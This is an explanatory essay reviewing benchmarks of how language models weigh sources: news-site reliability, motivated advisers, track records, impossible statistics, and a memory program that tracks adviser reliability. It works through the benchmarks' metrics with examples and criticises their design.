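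The researchers multiplied each true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim, and attributed the claim to one of 132 real news sites. The model answered the question first without seeing the claim, then again after reading that the site "said the answer is" the claimed number. Each site had a reliability score that combined several published sets of ratings. To separate reliability from popularity, the researchers chose 22 sites for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity.

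False numbers appeared under the names of reliable and unreliable sites alike, so a model's accuracy couldn't reveal whether it preferred the good ones.

The benchmark instead bases its measures on the update, the absolute difference between the model's first and second answers. Source discernment is the Spearman correlation between the update and the site's reliability. A Spearman correlation compares the rank order of two quantities, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Reliability propensity is the share of trial pairs in which the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site, with ties counting as half. The two trials in a pair have the same question and multiplier but different sites.

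Truth discernment is the Spearman correlation between the model's update and how much closer the source's claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. Correct defense is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps when a source contradicts them.

Suppose we ask the model how many ribs people normally have. The correct answer is 24, and its first answer is 20. Site A is reliable and site B is not.

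| Site | Claim | Second answer | Update | Improvement on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 | 4 | +4 |
| B | 24 | 21 | 1 | +4 |
| A | 48 | 26 | 6 | −20 |
| B | 48 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

The model moved further for A on both claims, so its reliability propensity is 1. Its source discernment is 0.89 rather than 1 because four different updates can't correlate perfectly with only two levels of reliability. Its truth discernment is 0 because its largest and smallest updates both followed a false claim. Correct defense doesn't apply because the model's first answer was wrong. If the model had started at 24, heard 48 and stayed at 24, that would have counted as a success.

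### Results for 13 models

The experiment included nearly 670,000 trials. The table shows six of the 13 models, none of which is now among the strongest available. The figures appear to combine all five versions of the prompt, because their margins of error are narrow.

| Model | Source discernment | Reliability propensity | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
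| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment or above 0.52 on reliability propensity. A listener who ignored source quality would score 0 and 0.50. Belief updates had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. The correlation with popularity was about twice as large, but each factor accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks.

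Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness. A model that knows nothing about a site's record may reasonably take a large readership as weak evidence of quality. The shortcut fails in this study because the researchers chose sites for which popularity is a poor guide to trustworthiness.

Newer models had higher truth discernment than older ones in all four pairs compared. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the three OpenAI pairs, but not in the Qwen pair. Source discernment showed no such trend. It rose by 0.03 from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, then fell by about as much from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

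When a model's first answer was wrong and it changed its mind, it moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of all trials) than towards it (21.3%). Across 65 combinations of model and question set, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones more often when the model's first answers were more accurate and it therefore had less need of the claims (correlation 0.58).

Four alternative prompts had mixed effects. Asking the model to rate the site's reliability before updating improved source discernment, and asking it to check its first answer improved correct defense. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth-related measures. Describing the task as Bayesian updating raised source discernment but lowered truth discernment, because models updated too much overall and gave up more of their correct answers. An evaluator who measured only source discernment would have mistaken this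 last prompt for an improvement.

### How a good listener can score near zero

The update is measured in the units of the question, so a model might move by 3 on a question about ribs and by 3 million on one about a country's population. Suppose a listener always moves 90% of the way to a good site's claim and 30% of the way to a bad site's. On one question, its source discernment is 1. On two questions with very different scales, it drops to 0.45, because even the bad site's update on the larger scale exceeds the good site's on the smaller one. With ten such questions it is 0.09, although the listener moves three times as far for the good site on every question.

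A source discernment of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence of indifference. Reliability propensity is much better evidence, because it compares updates on the same question. The listener in this example would score 1 on it, while real models scored 0.51 or 0.52.

Ties also pull reliability propensity towards one half. If 80% of pairs are ties and the reliable site wins 60% of the others, the score is 0.52. A model with no ties gets the same score if the reliable site wins 52% of pairs. The first model seldom responds differently to two sites but shows some judgement when it does, while the second hardly distinguishes them. In Learn2Discern, models kept their first answer in 48% of trials. If this made 48% of pairs ties, a score of 0.52 would mean that the reliable site won about 54% of the rest, which is still poor. Models that adopt every claim in full also produce ties, so a report should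 give the number of ties and the result without them.

A third problem is that the update has no sign, so moving away from a claim counts as trusting it. If the model's estimate starts at 20 and falls to 12 after an informant claims 48, the update is 8, the same as if the estimate had risen to 28. This matters most when some sources are worse than chance. Consider three informants who are right 10%, 50% and 90% of the time on yes/no questions. A calibrated listener's log-odds shift toward each informant's answer by −2.20, 0 and +2.20, which correlates perfectly with reliability. Without their signs, the shifts are 2.20, 0 and 2.20, and the correlation is zero.

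Another weakness of truth discernment is that it depends on the model's first answer. Consider a listener that moves halfway to every claim, regardless of its source or plausibility. If the listener's first answer is correct, the least accurate claims are the furthest from it and produce the largest updates, so its truth discernment is −1. If its first answer is ten times too high, the same policy gives +0.6 over the five multipliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of −0.25 may partly reflect this, since it abandoned 47% of its correct answers.

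Most of these problems would shrink if the evaluator divided the signed change by the distance to the claim:

share of gap closed = (second answer − first answer) / (claim − first answer).

The share of the gap closed is 0 if the model ignores the claim, 1 if it adopts it, and negative if it moves away. It has no units and is undefined when the claim matches the model's first answer. In the ribs example, the model closed all of the gap to A's true claim but only 21% of the gap to A's false one. For B, it closed 25% and 0%. These shares have a correlation of 0.89 with the improvement each claim offered, compared with 0 for the raw updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues used this share when they simulated how much truth discernment could reduce a model's errors, but they scored the real models on the raw update.

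### Sites the model may not know

A low score can also mean that the model lacks information about which sites are reliable. Many of the 132 sites are obscure, and a listener who can't tell which of two sites is more reliable should trust them equally. Greater skill at weighing evidence would not supply the missing information.

To separate inaccurate ratings of sites from a failure to update in line with those ratings, Ashkinaze and colleagues used the prompt that asks for a reliability rating. The models' ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, so the ratings contained some information about site quality. The models' belief updates correlated with the published scores at 0.089 and with their own ratings at 0.46. The researchers conclude that the models rate sites inaccurately and, since 0.46 is far below 1, that their updates only partly follow their ratings.

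The correlation of 0.46 is hard to interpret. The prompt told the model to update significantly for highly reliable sites and minimally for unreliable ones, so the figure partly measures how well the model follows an instruction that the normal prompt doesn't contain. The model also rated each site after reading the claim. An implausible number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update, producing a correlation even if the model had no information about the site. A cleaner design would collect the ratings in a separate conversation, before any claim appears, and then test whether updates under the normal prompt follow them. Sites that the model can't rate would form a separate group.

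The researchers ruled out one explanation for why a model might discount every site equally, which is that it has only the user's word that the site made the claim. They told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that a web search had verified the attribution, or presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. Each condition had 2,000 trials, enough to detect a large improvement but possibly not a small one.

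### What users want from a source-weighing model

Learn2Discern rests on three axioms. A model should update more for more reliable sources, update more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth, and not abandon a correct answer. To check whether these axioms matter to users, the researchers surveyed 299 American chatbot users, with quotas for age and sex. Respondents rated their agreement with each axiom from 1 to 9 and said whether they would stop trusting or using a chatbot that violated it.

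Most respondents endorsed all three principles. The share who answered above the midpoint was 96% for the principle about sources, 93% for the one about truth and 84% for the one about correct answers. The 96% figure comes from the 144 people in a second round, because the first round's example contained a wording error. Clear majorities also said that violations would reduce their trust and use.

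The survey justifies the claim that users care about what the benchmark measures. It can't establish that the principles describe good reasoning, and the third principle doesn't. The survey illustrated it with a chatbot that correctly says New York has 62 counties and then meets a source that says 72. Respondents knew which number was right, but a chatbot in that position does not. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the correct answer to a yes/no question, and a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts it. By Bayes' rule, the wrong answer now has a probability of 86%, so a calibrated listener should switch. It would then lose a point on correct defense, while a listener that never changes its mind would get full marks.

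Also, no one asked respondents how much more a model should change its beliefs in response to a good source than a poor one. The principle about sources is only that the change should be larger, and a correlation tests only that.

### Right order, wrong amount

Suppose three listeners start at 50% on a yes/no question. The first shifts by the prescribed amount, the second by three times that amount, and the third by a tenth of it.

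| Source is right | Calibrated listener's belief | Triples the shift | Cuts the shift to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 77% | 51% |
| 70% of the time | 70% | 93% | 52% |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 98% | 53% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 99.9% | 55% |

All three listeners' shifts have a correlation of exactly 1 with the prescribed shifts, using either rank correlation or Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. Yet for the best source, the second listener's residual is +4.39 and the third's is −1.98. The calibration slope would show both errors, since it is 3 for the second listener and 0.1 for the third. A listener whose shifts are right on average but vary from question to question would have a lower correlation than either, despite being better calibrated.

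Real models can rank sources sensibly and still give too much weight to the worst ones. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan, with instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. When a 4chan post contradicted a reliable document, OpenAI's o3 gave the reliable document's figure 97% to 99% of the time. When the post was the only relevant document, o3 repeated its figure 99% of the time instead of answering "I don't know".

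### Advisers with something to gain

A source can also mislead because it benefits from being believed. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models take this into account. Its benchmark comes from *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024), which works out how a Bayesian listener should treat an adviser with mixed motives.

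In the rational model, an adviser values an action by a weighted average of what it brings the listener, R_L, and what it brings the adviser, R_S:

joint reward = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S.

The weight λ measures the adviser's benevolence, from 0 (pure selfishness) to 1 (pure altruism). The adviser tends to recommend whatever has the higher joint reward, and a parameter β sets how consistently. The listener knows this and infers from the recommendation how good the product probably is.

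A two-option version shows the effect. A friend recommends one of two credit cards, each equally likely to be the better one. The better card is worth 1 to the listener and the worse card 0. The friend recommends a card with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)), where D is that card's joint reward minus the other's. With β = 4, λ = 0.5 and no bonus, D is 0.5 for the better card and −0.5 for the worse one, so the friend recommends the better card 88% of the time. The listener's belief that the recommended card is the better one should therefore rise from 50% to 88%.

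Now suppose the adviser earns a bonus worth 1 for recommending that card. D becomes 1 if the card is better and 0 if it is worse, so the adviser recommends it with probability 98% or 50%, respectively. Because the recommendation was fairly likely either way, belief that the card is better should rise only to 66%.

| Adviser's benevolence | Belief without a bonus | Belief with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
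| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% |

A bonus makes little difference if the adviser is devoted, and a purely selfish adviser's advice conveys nothing about the card's quality with or without one. How far each adviser should move the listener depends on β, which the listener can't observe. Doubling β raises the 88% to 98% but leaves the 66% almost unchanged. The rational model's ranking of the advisers is therefore more certain than these amounts.

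Wu and colleagues first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody intended to share. Two copies of a model estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player had a harder picture with the same answer, and then saw either the first player's advice, which could be dishonest, or the first player's actual guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards the actual guess than towards the advice, and further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. Both differences are in the right direction. When the models reasoned step by step, they usually closed more than 60% of the gap between their own estimate and the one they were shown, compared with 34% to 37% for people in the original study. The experiment had no benchmark for whether this was too much, which depends on how often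 the first player was right.

The second experiment adapted the scenarios from *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, in which an adviser who may profit recommends a credit card, a house or a medicine. Language models rated the product from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations of four advisers and four bonuses. In separate conversations, they rated each adviser's benevolence and how much each bonus would matter to the adviser. The researchers fed those two sets of ratings into the rational model and correlated its predictions with the product ratings.

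GPT-4o scored 0.91, Llama 3.3-70B 0.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.85. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and three small models between 0.29 and 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the prompt put it in the listener's place, but −0.14 when a user described the same situation and asked for its opinion.

These correlations test whether the model's ratings are consistent with its own opinions of the advisers, because the predictions start from those opinions. A model could score just as well if it considered strangers trustworthy and spouses untrustworthy, or if its product ratings ran only from 50 to 55. The format also helped the model score well. The model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, and only the adviser and the bonus changed, so it was obvious what the ratings should depend on.

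A high score doesn't show that a language model reasons as the rational model does. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* compared the rational model with a crude rule that subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence. The rule explained 31.9% of the variation in people's answers to scenarios like these, and the rational model explained 31.7%. The researchers could distinguish the two only after changing the scenarios so that a larger bonus also meant a better deal for the listener, for example by splitting the referral bonus. People then trusted well-paid advisers more. The rational model's predictions still correlated with their average answers at 0.96, while the subtraction rule's correlations were between −0.59 and −0.21. Wu and colleagues gave language models only the scenarios in which the adviser alone profits, so their results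 can't rule out that the models simply subtract incentive from benevolence.

### Real adverts

The third experiment replaced the short scenarios with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. GPT-4o first removed the brand names so models couldn't use prior information about the products. In separate conversations, each model then rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. The ranges below cover four versions of the prompt. The reminder was an instruction to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives.

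| Model | Short scenarios | YouTube | YouTube with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The researchers conclude that models become much less vigilant in realistic settings, partly because long transcripts distract them. With the reminder, correlations were generally higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest. But this comparison is shaky because six of its 24 correlations are zero to about 15 decimal places. Real ratings would hardly ever produce such values unless the fitted rational model predicted virtually the same value for every advert.

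The drop from 0.9 to 0.1 may also overstate how much the models' behaviour changed. A correlation depends on how much the sources differ as well as on how the listener treats them. If a listener responded to motives in the same way everywhere, with the same amount of random variation, and scored 0.90 across a wide range of advisers, it would score 0.46 among advisers whose motives varied a quarter as much and 0.20 among those whose motives varied a tenth as much. The advisers in the scenarios ranged from a stranger with a $1,000 bonus to a partner with none, whereas everyone in the YouTube sample was a paid promoter.

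Adverts also describe the product, and a sensible listener would use that information. The rational model doesn't include it, so a language model that took a detailed, checkable description into account would score lower. This also makes the reminder's success ambiguous. The reminder was an instruction to consider the two factors used to calculate the rational model's predictions, and the language models' ratings moved closer to those predictions. But nobody compared the ratings with the real quality of the products. Checking them against independent product reviews would show whether the reminder made the models better at judging adverts or only more suspicious of YouTubers.

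## Track records: recognising a reliable source and acting on it

The prompts that named news sites and YouTubers gave no past results, so a model that treated good and bad sources alike may not have known which was which. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by including each source's track record in the prompt, then test separately whether the model can identify the source with the better record and whether the record changes the model's answer.

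### Swapping two histories

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios to test both. In a typical one, the question is whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet, and two observers disagree. The prompt lists eight earlier reports from each observer and shows how many turned out to be correct: seven for one observer and four for the other. A second prompt is identical except that the observers have exchanged histories. If observer 1 supports answer A and observer 2 supports answer B, then

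swap effect = share choosing B when observer 2 has the better record − share choosing B when observer 1 has it.

The swap effect is 0 points if the exchange never changes the model's choice and 100 if the exchange always reverses it. Like the calibration slope, the swap effect is 0 both for a listener who believes everyone and for one who believes no one, so a model can't raise its score by becoming more suspicious of all sources.

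The swap is the third of five groups of prompts, which Zhang and colleagues call tracks. The first track contains factual questions about the scenario, including which observer had the better record. The second varies both observers' records together, along with the clarity of the evidence and whether the reports come from one observation or two. The fourth separates the time of an event from its position in the prompt, and repeated reports from independent ones. The fifth adds a trusted record of the answer, so that each response is clearly right or wrong. Each scenario produces 48 prompts, and the model receives each one in a fresh conversation, so answering the question about records can't remind the model of those records when it makes its choice.

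Of the thirteen models tested, two seldom gave a valid answer, and three others picked out the better record in only 49% to 87% of cases. The remaining eight almost always recognised it but differed widely in how much they used it. The table covers the 300 most closely matched scenarios. Its last column shows how much a model's choices changed when the reports appeared in a different position in the prompt.

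| Model | Recognised the better record | Swap effect | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

The order of the text affected Qwen3.5-27B far more than the observers' histories did, although order is not evidence. GPT-5.4 also made little use of the histories, but it responded to other evidence. Its choices changed by 75 points when a second report came from a separate observation instead of repeating the first.

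The models recognised the observers' records less fully than the table suggests. When the two observers had equal records, Qwen3.5-27B never identified them as equal. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol nearly always did, and both had large swap effects, so some of the gap between recognising a record and using it may come from understanding the records poorly. Poor understanding can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.4 gave an observer's exact number of correct reports 95% of the time and still had a swap effect of only 6.3.

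### How large the swap effect should be

Laplace's rule gives an estimated reliability of 0.8 for an observer who was right seven times in eight, and 0.5 for one who was right four times in eight. The first observer's report multiplies the odds by four, and the second's leaves the odds unchanged. A listener who starts at even odds should therefore always side with the observer who has the better record, which gives a swap effect of 100.

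But the scenarios also include a trusted record of where things were earlier in the day. Suppose that record shows the binder in the upper cabinet, and a listener thinks it 90% likely that nobody has moved it. If the better observer also reports the upper cabinet, the listener's belief that the binder is there rises to 97%. If the better observer reports the lower cabinet, the listener's belief in the upper cabinet falls to 69%. The listener has used the histories correctly, but chooses the upper cabinet both times and so has a swap effect of 0.

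Zhang and colleagues therefore treat neither choice as correct in these prompts. A score of 100 doesn't show that a model is calibrated either, since a model that always sided with the source with the better record, however small its lead, would also score 100.

### Restating the record and adding a principle

A follow-up experiment on three Qwen models provides some evidence against the charitable reading of a low score. Zhang and colleagues inserted extra text before the final question without adding new evidence. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, and another arranged them as a ledger. A third added a general principle to the ledger, telling the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of events. A control version added irrelevant text of similar length. The table gives the swap effects over all 500 scenarios.

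| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts restated as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts in prose raised the swap effect by 24.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 9.0 in Qwen3.6-27B. Adding the principle to the ledger raised it by a further 39.2 and 47.2 points respectively. A listener who had already weighed the histories properly would have no reason to respond to a restatement. Neglect of the histories therefore explains these two models' low original scores better than a strong belief in the earlier record does.

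The principle includes an instruction to consider past reliability, so some of its effect is simply the models following that instruction. But the two larger models did not fully follow its warning against treating repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support. A second speaker who merely relayed the first observation moved their choices by 13.6 and 17.4 points, slightly more than without the principle. Zhang and colleagues always combined the principle with the ledger, so the experiment doesn't show what the principle would do alone.

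When the prompt included a trusted record of the answer, all three models were right 100% of the time under every version, in 1,000 decisions each. Measuring only accuracy would have given Qwen3.6-27B the same perfect score whether its swap effect was 0.8 or 65.0. The models needed the histories only when nothing else settled the question, and those cases had no answer key.

### When the reliable source turns wrong

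Another way to test whether a model uses a track record is to have the reliable source make a mistake. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, then made the first peer wrong and the second right on the final question. A model that relied on the record should give the first peer's wrong answer, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the model used the history.

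After training on tasks of this kind, two models with about three billion parameters showed little of it. When they saw only the peers' answers, the reversal lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in three of four tests and raised it by 8 in the other. The percentages are consistent with tests of 74 questions, where 8 points would be six answers. When the models also saw the peers' reasoning, accuracy changed by no more than 5.4 points. A listener who can check an argument has less need of its author's record, so this smaller change isn't necessarily a fault. But the models were poor at checking. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 50% in every test, from as high as 86.5%.

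Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy similar to restating the facts. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then answers the new question using the profiles instead of the history. This raised one model's accuracy on programming questions from 50.0% to 75.7% without further training.

### An impossible interval

A source can also give evidence of its reliability by describing how it reached its answer. Pradhan and Goley test whether a model that can recognise bad statistics will trust an analyst less for using them, in workplace conversations where the analyst's estimate conflicts with those of other sources.

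The experiment covers six models and three scenarios: customer retention at a company, the return on an advertising campaign, and the prevalence of an infection. The analyst's message takes one of six forms. It can be a bare number, or a number with a sound method and valid, impossible or no statistics. It can also describe an unsuitable method in technical language, with or without statistics. The messages with valid and impossible statistics describe the method in identical words, so they form matched pairs.

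The retention message shows what "impossible" means. The analyst reports 75% retention among 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The analyst's margin is 0.03 points, which would need a sample of about eight million. The advertising message reports a p-value below the smallest that its method can produce, and the infection message reports a correlation of 0.97 between data sources too noisy to exceed about 0.75.

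In the isolated test, Pradhan and Goley asked each model to review only the analyst's message. Every model criticised every message, including the valid ones, so a review counted as a success only if it named the specific flaw. On that measure, all six models caught the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but none caught the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time.

This difference between scenarios affects how to interpret the main result. Pradhan and Goley argue that a source should be trusted no more when it gives impossible statistics than when it gives none. The table applies that standard to Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, which would be 25% under equal weighting.

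| Scenario | Named the flaw in isolation | Sound method, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Infection | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, the impossible interval gave the analyst no more influence than the sound method alone, so Opus met the standard. It failed in the advertising scenario, but there it usually couldn't identify the flaw even when asked to look for it. Only the infection scenario clearly shows that Opus can recognise the flaw and still gives the analyst more influence because of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. The models do therefore sometimes fail to act on flaws they can recognise, but this failure is less general than the combined results suggest. Averaged over models and scenarios, when the analyst was the only dissenter,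 impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones on Pradhan and Goley's 0-to-1 scale.

In their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned the impossible interval but still endorsed the analyst. Opus questioned it in 15% of the retention conversations and endorsed the analyst in 65% of those conversations. Sonnet questioned it in 29% and endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In one conversation, Sonnet called the interval suspicious and then gave an estimate of 52% to 55%, much closer to the analyst's 49% than to the others' average of 82%.

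A model might move towards the analyst's number because a precise figure is a strong anchor. To check this, Pradhan and Goley asked which source the model would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. When the analyst's statistics were impossible, the models still chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time, so anchoring can't fully explain the analyst's influence. But this control doesn't show that the models found the statistics convincing, because the other sources offered little or no method, and an analyst with a sound method and one absurd interval might still be the best of the four. Opus chose the analyst 97% of the time with no statistics and 84% with impossible ones, so the bad figures somewhat reduced the analyst's credibility.

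Pradhan and Goley also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of two open models. When the analyst's message appeared alone, probes trained on one scenario could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another, with an average score of 0.87 or 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source conversation, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The probes could have missed a more complex signal, but the drop suggests that these models often fail to evaluate the statistics while combining sources, rather than evaluating them and ignoring the result of that evaluation. The same could be true of the observers' histories, since a model's answer to a direct question about them doesn't show that it compared them when making its choice.

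### How far a record should reach

A source's good record on one subject may be poor evidence of its reliability on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how widely six models apply such a record. In the third of its three studies, two residents of a fictional village forecast the river level each week for twenty weeks. One is right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorses explanations of village events, such as a recurring fever that might come from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. The prompts contain eight such pairs of natural and spiritual explanations and never give the true cause.

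The models rated each explanation from 0 to 100, and the source contrast is

D = rating when the stronger forecaster endorses it − rating when the weaker one does.

For a new river forecast that starts at even odds, Laplace's rule gives a belief of 86% after the stronger forecaster's endorsement and 50% after the weaker one's, so D should be about 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, at 37.8, while GPT-5 had 19.3 and Llama 3.3-70B had 15.5.

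There is no prescribed value for the explanations, because a record of forecasting a river well doesn't establish how much someone knows about fevers or ghosts. Five models gave the record considerable weight on natural causes (18 to 30 points) and almost none on spiritual ones (−0.1 to 5.8). Llama gave it little weight on either.

For most models, starting near zero doesn't explain why ratings of the spiritual explanations moved so little. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated unendorsed spiritual explanations at 3.7 on average. If it had applied the record in full, the stronger forecaster's endorsement would have raised a belief of 3.7% to about 20%, a contrast of 16 points, but the actual contrast was 0.3. A near-zero start could explain the result for Qwen3.5-27B, which started at 0.0, because no finite evidence can move a belief of zero.

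Guan checked this by asking the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, which raised the starting beliefs to between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the record only 5 to 9 points of weight on spiritual causes, compared with 25 or 26 on natural ones. The gap disappeared for Qwen.

### A positive interaction without a gain

Guan also varied the stronger forecaster's account of the method. In one version the forecaster reads a measuring post in the water, and in another a river spirit provides the forecasts. Does crediting a spirit make the forecaster more persuasive about spiritual causes? The usual statistic for such a question is an interaction, a difference between differences:

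I = (D for spiritual causes − D for natural causes) with the spirit − the same difference with the post.

The statistic I was positive in all six models, and more than twice its standard error in three of them (Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek). The contrasts behind it show that the spirit did not make the forecaster more credible about spiritual causes, although a positive I could suggest that it did. The last row is an invented listener for whom the spirit would have that effect.

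| Listener | Natural causes: post → spirit | Spiritual causes: post → spirit | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 → 14.3 | 0.0 → −2.1 | +2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.9 → 7.9 | 0.5 → −4.0 | +10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 → −4.7 | 4.3 → 3.4 | +15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 → 5.2 | 2.3 → −0.1 | +15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0 → 14.1 | −0.2 → 0.9 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −2.2 → −13.1 | 0.0 → −6.7 | +4.2 |
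| Invented listener | 20.0 → 20.0 | 0.0 → 15.0 | +15.0 |

Different changes in trust can produce almost the same interaction, because I equals the change in D for spiritual causes minus the change in D for natural causes. For the invented listener the changes are +15.0 and 0, so I is +15.0. For GPT-5 they are −0.9 and −16.2, so I is +15.3, even though GPT-5 came to trust the forecaster less about natural causes and no more about spiritual ones.

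A listener who treats the two kinds of claim identically can still produce a positive interaction. Suppose the stronger forecaster's endorsement multiplies the odds of any explanation by 6 with the measuring post and by 2 with the spirit, while the weaker forecaster's endorsement has no effect. A natural explanation that starts at 40% rises to 80% with the post and 57% with the spirit, so its contrast falls by 22.9 points. A spiritual explanation that starts at 4% rises to 20% with the post and 7.7% with the spirit, so its contrast falls by only 12.3 points. The interaction is +10.5, the same as Sonnet's, although the listener's trust fell by the same amount in log-odds for both kinds of claim.

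Guan reports the separate contrasts, draws the right conclusion from them, and identifies one case in which the interaction does reflect a gain. When Sonnet answered as a resident of the village of spirits, its contrast for spiritual causes was 2.0 with the post and 20.8 with the spirit, which accounts for about 19 of the 24 points in its interaction. Llama's contrast also rose in that setting, from −15.6 to 3.8, but it was 4.4 when the forecaster gave no account of the method. The post had lowered Llama's trust, and the spirit had left it almost unchanged. A comparison between two accounts therefore also needs a condition with no account.

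The loss on natural causes may arise because Haiku and Qwen distrust any method that nobody can check, not just spirits. When the forecaster instead claimed an intuitive sense of the river, Haiku's contrast for natural causes was 10.5 and Qwen's was 11.4, no higher than with the spirit.

### Keeping the record outside the prompt

If models overlook records in their prompts, a separate program could keep the records for them. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes such a program for a language model that consults six others as advisers. Each time someone verifies an answer, the program updates a regression that predicts whether an adviser is right. The prediction depends on the adviser's identity and on the central model's internal representations of the question and the proposed answer, so the program can rate an adviser reliable on one kind of question and unreliable on another.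 It then reduces the central model's attention to text from the less reliable advisers.

The regression scores a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. If μ is the predicted score and v its uncertainty, the estimated reliability is

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + v)),

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. In the simplest version, with one adviser, one kind of question and a standard starting uncertainty, p begins at 0.50. It rises to 0.72 after two correct answers and falls to 0.59 after a wrong one. Laplace's rule gives 0.75 and 0.60, so the two start out much alike.

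As the record of an adviser who is right with probability r grows, μ approaches 2r − 1 and v approaches zero, so p approaches Φ(2r − 1). This limit is 0.79 for an adviser who is right 90% of the time and 0.84 for one who is never wrong. In this simple case, the formula ranks advisers correctly but underestimates the best ones however much evidence accumulates.

Feng and colleagues compared the program's estimates with outcomes in two ways. The first used the central model, whose ability the program estimates in the same way as the advisers'. These estimates broadly followed the model's measured accuracy over time, and when the researchers grouped questions by estimated ability, accuracy rose steadily from group to group. This confirms the order of the estimates but not the distances between them, because a compressed scale like the one above would pass the same test.

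The second comparison depends on the advisers' estimates. Let T be the highest reliability among the advisers' answers and κ the central model's estimated accuracy alone. The program predicts its accuracy with advice as

Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ),

where ρ is its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice and δ is the harm from bad advice. It learns both from past results. The predicted gain from advice is this figure minus κ. Feng and colleagues sorted questions into 16 groups by predicted gain and found that the real gain rose with it. The real gain also crossed zero close to where the prediction did, so the program was roughly right about when advice would start to hurt.

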